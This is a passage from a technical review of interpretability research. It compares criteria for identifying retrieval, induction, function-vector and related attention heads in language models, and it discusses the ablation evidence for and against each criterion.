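
Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on new needle tests below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. The masked models still wrote fluently but made things up, such as a recommendation to go to the beach. Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles, but it made little difference when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

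Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that those heads do something other than retrieval, which follows only if all retrieval is copying. Their masking experiments cannot settle whether it is, because they again tested the selected heads on questions that a model can answer by copying. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve how models handle long texts, still uses the score to identify retrieval heads.

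### Questions that share no words with the answer

People often ask about a document in words that the document does not use. For *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built a harder needle test whose questions share very few words with the needle, so a model cannot find the right sentence by matching words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a needle that reads "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and a question that asks which character has been to Dresden, which requires the model to connect the opera house with the city.

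Small models do poorly at this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with about 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with about 32,000. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

If the needle is about Yuki and the Eiffel Tower, a head might attend most to "Tower" as the model generates "Yuki", and its output might strongly raise the logit of "Yuki". Because the attended token differs from the generated one, the second condition fails and this step adds nothing to the head's score. A head that always works this way scores exactly zero, however much it contributes. Lowering the cut-off would not distinguish it from the other heads that score zero.

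A head can read from "Tower" and write "Yuki" because heads read from the residual stream, which at that position can contain much more than the word itself. If "Yuki" comes earlier in the sentence, heads in earlier layers may have added the name to the stream at "Tower". A later head can then read the name from there.

The token "Yuki" is in the needle too, so some other head could copy it directly. NoLiMa removes the overlap between the question and the needle but keeps the overlap between the needle and the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which adapts the benchmark, describes each needle as a character's name plus a single fact. Token matching can therefore find heads that copy the name in the final step, but not heads that get the name from the landmark.

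Gema and colleagues found that the top head's copying score averaged 0.97 on ordinary needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. With a cut-off of 0.1, a researcher would conclude that the model had no retrieval heads for NoLiMa.

Part of this drop may come from how the score works. In the original needle test, the model repeats most of the needle, while a NoLiMa answer is only two to five tokens long. Under the original formula, a head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would score 0.17. The low scores do not prove that copying heads play no part in NoLiMa. Removing heads is a better test of whether the criterion finds the right ones.

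### Scoring heads by what they write

Gema and colleagues proposed an alternative in July 2026 called Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. It starts from $\phi$, a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer. When the model generates the correct token $y_t$, the contribution from position *j* is

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j} \left( u_{y_t} \cdot W_O v_{t,j} \right) .$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly the vector that the head would write from that position points towards the answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, it is about zero for head A, so doubling the head's attention would change almost nothing. It is about 16 for head B, so an attention weight of just 0.08 contributes 1.3.

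The next step checks whether the contribution comes from the needle. Some heads may raise the logit of "Yuki" wherever they read, perhaps because the name is common in the test. To cancel such effects, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of *n* tokens and *N* positions in total,

$$\Phi_t^+ = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}, \qquad \Phi_t^- = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} .$$

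The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The researchers illustrate this with a 12-token needle and 3,000 positions. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3. Without scaling, the head would appear to get most of the answer from irrelevant text. After scaling, 12 irrelevant tokens contribute only 0.23 on average, so the difference is about 4.5.

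Finally, LOCOS averages this difference over every step at which the model generated a correct answer token:

$$S = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left( \Phi_t^+ - \Phi_t^- \right)$$

The set $A$ includes only steps from trials in which the model's output contained more than half of the correct answer. Each step has equal weight, and scores can be negative.

LOCOS and the copying score identify the same retrieval heads when three conditions hold. The head must write the vector of whatever token it reads, the vectors of different tokens must be nearly at right angles, and the head must concentrate its attention on one position. Copying heads nearly meet these conditions on ordinary needle tests, which explains why token matching works there. A head that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki" violates the first condition.

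### What happens without the selected heads

Gema and colleagues compared the criteria on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They selected heads on one set of NoLiMa questions and tested them on 800 others, with 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text.

The ablation replaced each selected head's query vector with its average over 50 sample questions. The head could still write output, but it now spread its attention roughly evenly over the text, whatever the question was, so it could no longer pick out the needle.

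The researchers measured performance with ROUGE-L, which scores the model's output from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the correct answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 of its 1,152 heads ablated.

| Selection criterion | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Token matching on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
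| Attention to the needle, without token matching | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were removed. Ablating five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321. Ablating five token-matching heads left it at 0.406 or raised it to 0.428, depending on which test the researchers used to select them. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

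Token matching therefore missed heads that Qwen3-8B depends on for this task. The heads it did find were also relevant, since ablating 50 of them lowered the score by up to about a quarter.

The control in the fourth row of the table helps explain the misses. It keeps the LOCOS procedure but replaces $\phi$ with the attention weight $\alpha$, which ignores what the head writes. On the same NoLiMa questions, the score was 0.337 with token matching, 0.148 with this control, and zero with LOCOS, which also measures what the head writes. The control therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between token matching and LOCOS on this model. Much of the problem with the copying score seems to be that it requires an identical token.

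Results for the other models were mixed. LOCOS clearly did more damage than the attention-only control on Qwen3-32B (a score of 0.077 against 0.346 with 50 heads ablated) and on Gemma-3-12B. The two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control did more damage at both 20 heads (0.118 against 0.369 for LOCOS) and 50 heads.

Gema and colleagues tried to explain this exception with a tuned lens, a trained linear map that estimates how later layers will change a head's output. Using it to select heads closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but when they ablated only a few, it selected heads whose removal did less damage. They concluded that in this model, where heads attend was a better guide to their importance than any measure they had tried of what heads write. Measuring what heads write made selection more reliable across the six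 models, but did not improve it in every one.

### Are these really retrieval heads?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so ablating them might hurt the answer even if they don't retrieve anything. To address this circularity, Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from outside the needle. Ablating 50 of these heads did no more damage than ablating random heads.

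This control is weaker than it looks. The researchers' derivation shows that a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and pushes the correct answer down, and nobody would expect removing such a head to hurt retrieval. The ablation also works by making a head's attention nearly uniform, which may have little effect on a head that already gathers its contribution from all over the text.

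Tests on other tasks give better evidence. The researchers asked the models which country a city belongs to, 100 questions about well-known facts, and simple sums such as 47 + 23. None of these requires finding information in a long text. They then subtracted the relative drop in accuracy on these tasks from the relative drop on NoLiMa:

$$DS = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the NoLiMa score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the other tasks, and $R_0$ and $P_0$ are their values before ablation. A value of 1 means that the ablation eliminated retrieval and left the other abilities intact. LOCOS reached the highest peak of any criterion in all six models. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed near its original level, so general damage to the models does not explain the loss of retrieval.

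These short questions don't show what else the heads do with long texts. For example, the heads might also help a model follow an instruction from much earlier in a conversation.

Ablating the heads that LOCOS finds also harmed performance on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though performance on NoLiMa fell faster in all six. Gema and colleagues infer that some of these heads serve both literal and non-literal retrieval, while others serve only non-literal retrieval. The faster drop on NoLiMa may also reflect its difficulty, because it takes less damage to make a model fail a test it barely passes than one it passes easily.

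The researchers also tried two benchmarks that they had not used to select the heads. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. The BABILong tasks they used require a model to follow an object through a story, for instance by working out that a football is in the kitchen because Daniel picked it up and then went there. Many places appear in the story, so copying a place name is not enough.

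Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while ablating random heads changed it by more than 0.05 in only one.

But ablating LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12. On MuSiQue, ablating token-matching heads did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because questions that combine several facts also need some literal copying. On BABILong, ablating token-matching heads slightly improved Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, while ablating LOCOS heads harmed every model. So in at least some models, each criterion misses heads that the other finds.

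### What LOCOS would miss

To use LOCOS, researchers must know the correct answer and which passage contains it, and they need trials in which the model answers correctly. NoLiMa questions meet these requirements, but many behaviors that matter for safety do not. A model could phrase a misleading answer in many ways, and it might draw on information from an entire conversation.

Even when the answer is known, LOCOS misses indirect effects, because $\phi$ covers only a head's direct path to the output. In the Dresden example, one head might connect the opera house with the city, and a later head might use this connection to find Yuki. The first head writes something about Dresden, not about Yuki, so its score could be close to zero even though the answer depends on it. LOCOS also measures contributions only when the model generates the answer, so it does not score what a head does while the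 model is processing the question. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced in Qwen3-4B, indirect effects made up most of the heads' influence.

The direct-path assumption may also favor heads near the end of the model, where fewer layers remain to change their output. In Qwen3-8B, the groups of heads with the highest LOCOS scores were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with a score based on patching one head at a time, which captures indirect effects. That score also favored late layers, so the pattern is probably not just an artifact of the direct-path assumption. But the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

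LOCOS also ranked several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B highly, while patching did not. These heads may be false positives whose output later layers cancel, or real contributors that patching misses because other heads can do the same job. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

The comparison with the rest of the text can also hide heads. If a head gathers evidence for the answer evenly from the needle and everything around it, $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ are equal and its score is zero. The researchers accept this limitation to find heads that retrieve from one particular passage, and note that LOCOS may miss heads that use context more diffusely. LOCOS also scores only attention heads, so it leaves out any part that neurons play in retrieval.

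Gema and colleagues recommend combining several criteria when deciding which parts of a model's stored context to compress. Combining criteria would also make sense for an audit, although it would not fix a weakness that all the criteria share.

### Heads that find the passage before the answer begins

Another criterion finds many heads that token matching misses, even though it also depends only on attention. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much each head attends to the relevant passages from the words of the question:

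$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{i \to j}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A_{i \to j}$ is the head's attention from token *i* of the question to token *j* of a passage. The score does not require the head to attend to particular words in a relevant passage, and researchers can compute it without knowing the answer. It can therefore identify heads that find the passage before the model starts to answer, whereas token matching and LOCOS measure heads only from the start of the answer.

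The researchers selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B using just 70 questions about long chat histories. Only eight of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by token matching. When they masked the 32 heads they had selected, the model failed almost completely on the ordinary needle test. Masking the top 32 token-matching heads caused a much smaller decline.

The copying score missed important heads even on needle tests, the type of test it was designed for. The researchers had used needle tests to select the token-matching heads and a different task to select their own.

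Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the test data, so they also tested each change separately. They ranked passages from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, by how much attention the passages received from each set of heads, and measured how many relevant passages ranked near the top.

| Score | Data for selecting heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | Needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
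| Attention from the question | Needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Attention from the question | Chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing the score and changing the data helped about equally on Llama, but the new score accounted for most of the gain on Qwen. The comparison somewhat favors the new criterion, because it ranks passages by attention and the criterion selects heads that attend to relevant passages. It also provides little evidence about what the heads write.

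Their choice of heads was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the selection with separate sets of 128 questions, any two lists of 64 heads had between 50 and 57 in common. A stable list can still omit important heads, since a criterion can miss the same type of head in every sample. Gema and colleagues did not include these heads in their comparison, so it is unclear whether LOCOS would outperform them on NoLiMa.

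### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

All these scores are averages over many questions, so they can hide heads that are important only occasionally. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the token-matching rule separately for each token the model generated. Their needle contained a "magic word" of random characters, which the model could not have seen in training.

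In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. In Qwen3-8B, 415 of 1,152 heads did. The active heads also changed a lot between steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of heads active at consecutive steps (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.28.

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the heads that ranked highest on average. The similarity was 0.35 for the top 20 and only 0.12 for the top 100. The lower figure still means that the top 100 contained nearly all the heads active at a typical step. If 13 heads are active and all of them are in the top 100, the similarity is only 13/100, or 0.13. This contradicts their conclusion that even a broad fixed list leaves out most of the active heads.

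So the fixed ranking was better than the researchers suggest. Many of the heads that matter at a given moment fall outside the top 20, but few fall outside the top 100. Still, at least 138 heads outside the top 100 were active at some point, and an average over many steps gives little indication of when they might matter.

To test whether the active heads were necessary, the researchers ran each step twice, recording which heads were copying in the first run and masking them in the second. This damaged retrieval far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Other heads, including some from the fixed top 20, partly compensated, but masking 20 active heads still reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. The method has an advantage over a fixed list because the researchers selected heads after seeing which ones attended to the token the model was about to generate.

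The researchers found a similar pattern in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Copying is less useful for these questions, so they scored heads by the share of their attention that went to the supporting facts. In a practical test, they used five heads to choose which parts of a text the model could see. Selecting new heads at each step gave better answers than using a fixed set in four of five models, though the difference was tiny in Llama-2-13B. The fixed set did better in Llama-3.2-3B.

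### Three criteria, three sets of heads

Research on models that process images shows how much the choice of criterion can matter even when every candidate depends on attention. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the average attention it gives to the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze}(h) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

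Here $A_{k,k}$ is the head's attention to panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*. A head scores highly only if its attention shifts to whichever panel the question is about.

They compared this with two published criteria. One selects "image heads", which attend to the image as a whole much more than other heads in the same layer do. The other selects "localization heads", which concentrate their attention on a small area. All three criteria seem like reasonable ways to find the heads that determine what the model attends to.

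Their top-ten lists were almost entirely different. The gaze and localization lists shared one head, and the other pairs shared none. Among the top 100, each pair shared between 26 and 43 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance, and only 13 heads were on all three lists.

The researchers then forced the selected heads to attend to one panel and asked the model about the comic strip. Another AI model judged which panel the answer described. The table shows how often that panel was the one the researchers had chosen. Guessing would match it 16.7% of the time.

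| Number of heads | Gaze | Image | Localization | Random heads from similar layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |

The top ten image heads were no better than random heads, but the top 100 were quite effective. A researcher who tested only the top ten might have dismissed a criterion that could find useful heads.

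The test favored the gaze score, which selects heads whose attention moves between panels, because the experiment moves attention in the same way. The test also shows what heads can do when researchers control their attention, which may differ from what they do normally. Even so, the gaze score missed some heads that can influence the output. When Gandikota and Bau redirected the attention of 100 random heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking, the model described the chosen panel 38.6% of the time, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

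## Induction heads and the heads that drive few-shot learning

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model will often continue with "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. This is few-shot learning, one form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt without any change to its weights. An early and influential explanation was that induction heads, a type of copying head, are mainly responsible for few-shot learning. Induction heads are easy to test for, but the test misses most of the heads that matter most for few-shot learning.

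### How induction heads became the explanation

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a Harry Potter novel, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. In the simplest version, two heads do this together. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" holds information about "Mrs". The induction head matches the current "Mrs" to that information, attends to "Dursley" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training.

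Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the researchers' measure of in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads, and they showed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, the heads formed and in-context learning increased.

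Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning by this measure. The researchers did not run removal experiments on their largest models, and they described their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

### What the induction score measures

The usual test for induction heads applies only the attention half of Olsson and colleagues' definition to repeated random tokens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequence of $T = 50$ tokens, given twice in a row, and calculates

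$$S_I = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} A_{T+i \to i+1} .$$

Here $A_{T+i \to i+1}$ is the head's attention from token *i* of the second copy to token *i* + 1 of the first. A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the token that followed the current one in the first copy. The study sets its cut-off where the ranked scores level off, but always excludes heads that score below 0.1 and keeps those above 0.3.

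The attention score doesn't measure the other half of the definition, the head's effect on the logit, and some heads meet one condition much better than the other. Olsson and colleagues described a head that helps with translation and scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest attention scores in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model made the token they attended to less likely.

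Random tokens are useful because a model can predict them only from repetition, not from grammar or memorized phrases. For the same reason, they can reveal only verbatim copying. Random sequences contain no meaning to translate and no task to infer, so the test cannot detect heads that translate or infer tasks. Most tokens in the second copy have appeared only once before, so the test also cannot show how a head chooses between several earlier occurrences.

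A head with a high score may do more than copy, as the translation head does, and a low score means only that the head does not attend in this way on repeated sequences of random tokens.

### Function-vector heads

Other researchers had found heads that seem to carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a *function vector*. Adding this vector to the model's internal state often lets the model perform the task without useful examples.

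Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To calculate a head's function-vector score on the capitals task, they would:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Call this average $\bar{a}$.
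2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, giving "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the head's output with $\bar{a}$, and measure how much the model's prediction of the correct answer $y$ improves.

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. Since $\bar{a}$ is an average over prompts about many countries, it carries little information about Cairo in particular, but it can still encode that the task is to name a capital. The function-vector score measures an effect on the output, so it can find heads that never copy anything.

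Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20 heads, so the lists would share one to three. A researcher who selected heads by induction score would miss nearly all the top function-vector heads.

The cut-off explains part of this. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. Selecting the top 10% by induction score instead of the top 2% would include many of them, along with many heads that are neither type.

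### Ablation with exclusion

Because the scores are correlated, removing heads with high induction scores also removes some function-vector heads, which can make induction heads seem more important than they are. To separate the effects of the two types of head, Yin and Steinhardt used *ablation with exclusion*. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested each model on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the function-vector scores.

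Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The two types were about equally important in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models got larger.

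The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures how much they help with few-shot tasks. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it. This bias does not affect the finding that removing induction heads has a weak effect, although other heads may have compensated for their removal.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary model, one started with a few layers that the researchers duplicated during training, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks than induction heads did. But when the researchers removed a large share of the induction heads, the other two models lost more few-shot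 performance than the ordinary one. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how a model is built as well as on its size.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The earlier and later findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts text as it reads more of it. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, their measure is

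$$D = L_{50} - L_{500} ,$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the model's average losses (prediction errors) on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the *token-loss difference*. Olsson and colleagues knew that other researchers used the term "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks. They preferred the token-loss difference because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and acknowledged that it could not isolate particular behaviors.

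When Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank in larger models. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning was therefore largely right by the measure originally used to support it.

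Kapl and colleagues' results help explain the reversal. When they removed 9% of heads, chosen by function-vector score, the models' predictions became worse early in the text, and the damage then largely leveled off. When they removed induction heads, the damage kept growing with position. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at a later token from the loss at an earlier one, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. For example, if removing a group of heads raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.9 at token 500, the model has become worse at both positions, but $D$ is still 0.4.

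Repetition also strongly affects the measure. In Şahin and colleagues' training data, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same stretch of text, so an induction head could predict them by copying. When they calculated the token-loss difference only at positions where copying would not help, the sudden improvement early in training disappeared.

The choice of measure still affects what researchers conclude. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested in-context learning in small models by asking them to complete a copied sequence, and found that removing the top induction head made the models worse at this task. This is good evidence that induction heads copy, but little evidence about whether they help a model infer a task. Even on this test, removing the MLP block in the same layer hurt performance about as much or more.

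### Whether few-shot learning grows out of copying

Induction heads might still be necessary during training, even if a finished model depends more on other heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction.

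Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention between more uses. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits less well with their finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores are also important. Either way, the result of a search depends on when in training researchers run it, because the same head could pass the induction test early and fail it later, while becoming more important for few-shot tasks.

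Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by training a model with less reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the model's errors on any token it could predict by repeating an earlier pair of tokens. They compared this billion-parameter model with an ordinary one of the same size on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, where a model has to generate the answer instead of copying it.

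| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8 (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example had the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last row is needed because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in the examples by chance. The ordinary model got some of its accuracy by copying such answers. When the researchers prevented this copying, the HAPAX model did better. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. Function-vector heads developed in the HAPAX model and remained important.

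This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. Few-shot learning may still need some induction to develop, since HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it. The evidence is also limited because both models had low accuracy and the main comparison used one training run of each, though supplementary runs gave similar results.

By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) interprets its results as causal evidence that induction heads are a foundation for in-context learning. Changes to the training data that strengthened the heads also improved in-context learning, and changes that weakened them made it worse. Highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code, had the most influence on when the heads formed. But such text could also help a model learn from context in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate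 the heads' contribution.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction by adding short sequences of repeated random tokens to the training data. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, holding computation constant. In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text, but few-shot performance was about the same. A stronger induction score therefore did not reliably indicate better few-shot learning.

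The results for the largest model size fit that conclusion less well. At that size, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger induction heads and did better on a set of simple tasks, such as capitalizing words and selecting items. Removing its top induction heads lowered its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads.

This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little more than random ones. But Sabry and Belz do not describe excluding function-vector heads, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. A model can also do some of these tasks partly by copying, such as selecting an item from a list.

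### Heads that copy words instead of tokens

The induction score can miss heads involved even in copying. A model may split a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy such a word as a unit. They call these *concept induction heads*, as distinct from *token induction heads*, which copy one token at a time.

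Their test used a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by just "w". They recorded each head's output at the token before the second "w" and patched it into a prompt whose first half consisted of other random tokens. If the patch made "ax" more likely to follow "w", the head was supplying information about a token two steps ahead, which suggests it was representing the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

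The two scores were uncorrelated in the four models tested, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads tended to attend to the end of a word, where models often gather information about its meaning, while token heads attended to the next token to copy. The standard induction test would probably miss many concept heads, because it measures only attention to the next token and uses sequences without meaningful words.

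The researchers then gave each model a list of ten words and asked it to produce a second list that either copied or transformed the first. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Second list | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy fell | Little effect |
| The same random tokens | Little effect | Copying failed |
| The same English words | Little effect | Little effect |

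The model could copy English words by either route, so removing one type of head had little effect on this task. The results for two other models were similar, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence instead. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped "not without pleasure", and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8B, with the same number of token heads removed, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. A developer who disabled only token heads to stop a model from revealing a confidential document might therefore prevent exact quotation but not paraphrase.

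Concept heads and function-vector heads also seem to have different roles in translation. The researchers took the output of Llama-2-7B's concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt whose correct answer was a different word in Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The roles are not completely separate, since the head with the highest concept score in both Llama models also had the highest function-vector score.

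### Other mechanisms that the scores can miss

Some heads resemble induction heads but write an operation instead of a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every answer in the examples is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". To continue the pattern, the model has to add one to a new sum, so it can't copy an earlier answer. The study found a group of heads that each write a different part of this "+1" operation into the residual stream, and only their combined output implements it fully.

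The function-vector score can miss heads too, because researchers calculate it from prompts with examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that function vectors from written instructions depend on mostly different heads. Yang, Li and colleagues looked for heads that the model uses for both kinds of prompt by translating each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembled. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a country's capital, some heads' outputs translated to words such as "cities", which describe the task instead of giving the answer.

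On average, 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Patching their average output from either kind of prompt into a prompt with no task information, such as "Japan:", raised accuracy. The heads were less active when the model answered incorrectly, and boosting them corrected some of the errors.

This criterion depends on what a head writes, but it still works by matching words. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of the ten words closest to its output is on a list the researchers prepared for the task. The criterion would miss a head whose output can be interpreted only after later layers process it, or one that represents a task in a way the researchers did not anticipate.

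Copying heads also have to handle features of ordinary text that random tokens lack. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model read passages from novels. It excluded tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to read, and found that the standard induction pattern accounted for only 1.7% of the remaining attention. Induction may still be important, because a small amount of attention can have a large effect on the output.

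Oskin also studied 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word. A common word such as "the" has many earlier occurrences, so the heads must favor some over others. He compared their choices with a simple rule that picks the occurrence whose preceding words best match the current ones. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice correctly predicted the model's next token and the rule's did not. In roughly four-fifths of those cases, the word before the chosen occurrence differed from the word before the current one. For example, after "to pay the", the heads pointed to "to tell the coach" in the preceding scene, which suggests that they used the scene's content to choose.

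These cases are only about 8% of the times the heads made a prediction. They were bound to have little overlap in wording, because Oskin selected cases where the heads disagreed with a rule that favors overlap. He did not measure how common such occurrences are in general. He also did not ablate the heads, so the experiment shows that their attention predicts the model's output, but not that the model depends on them.

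## Neurons and features described by their strongest activations

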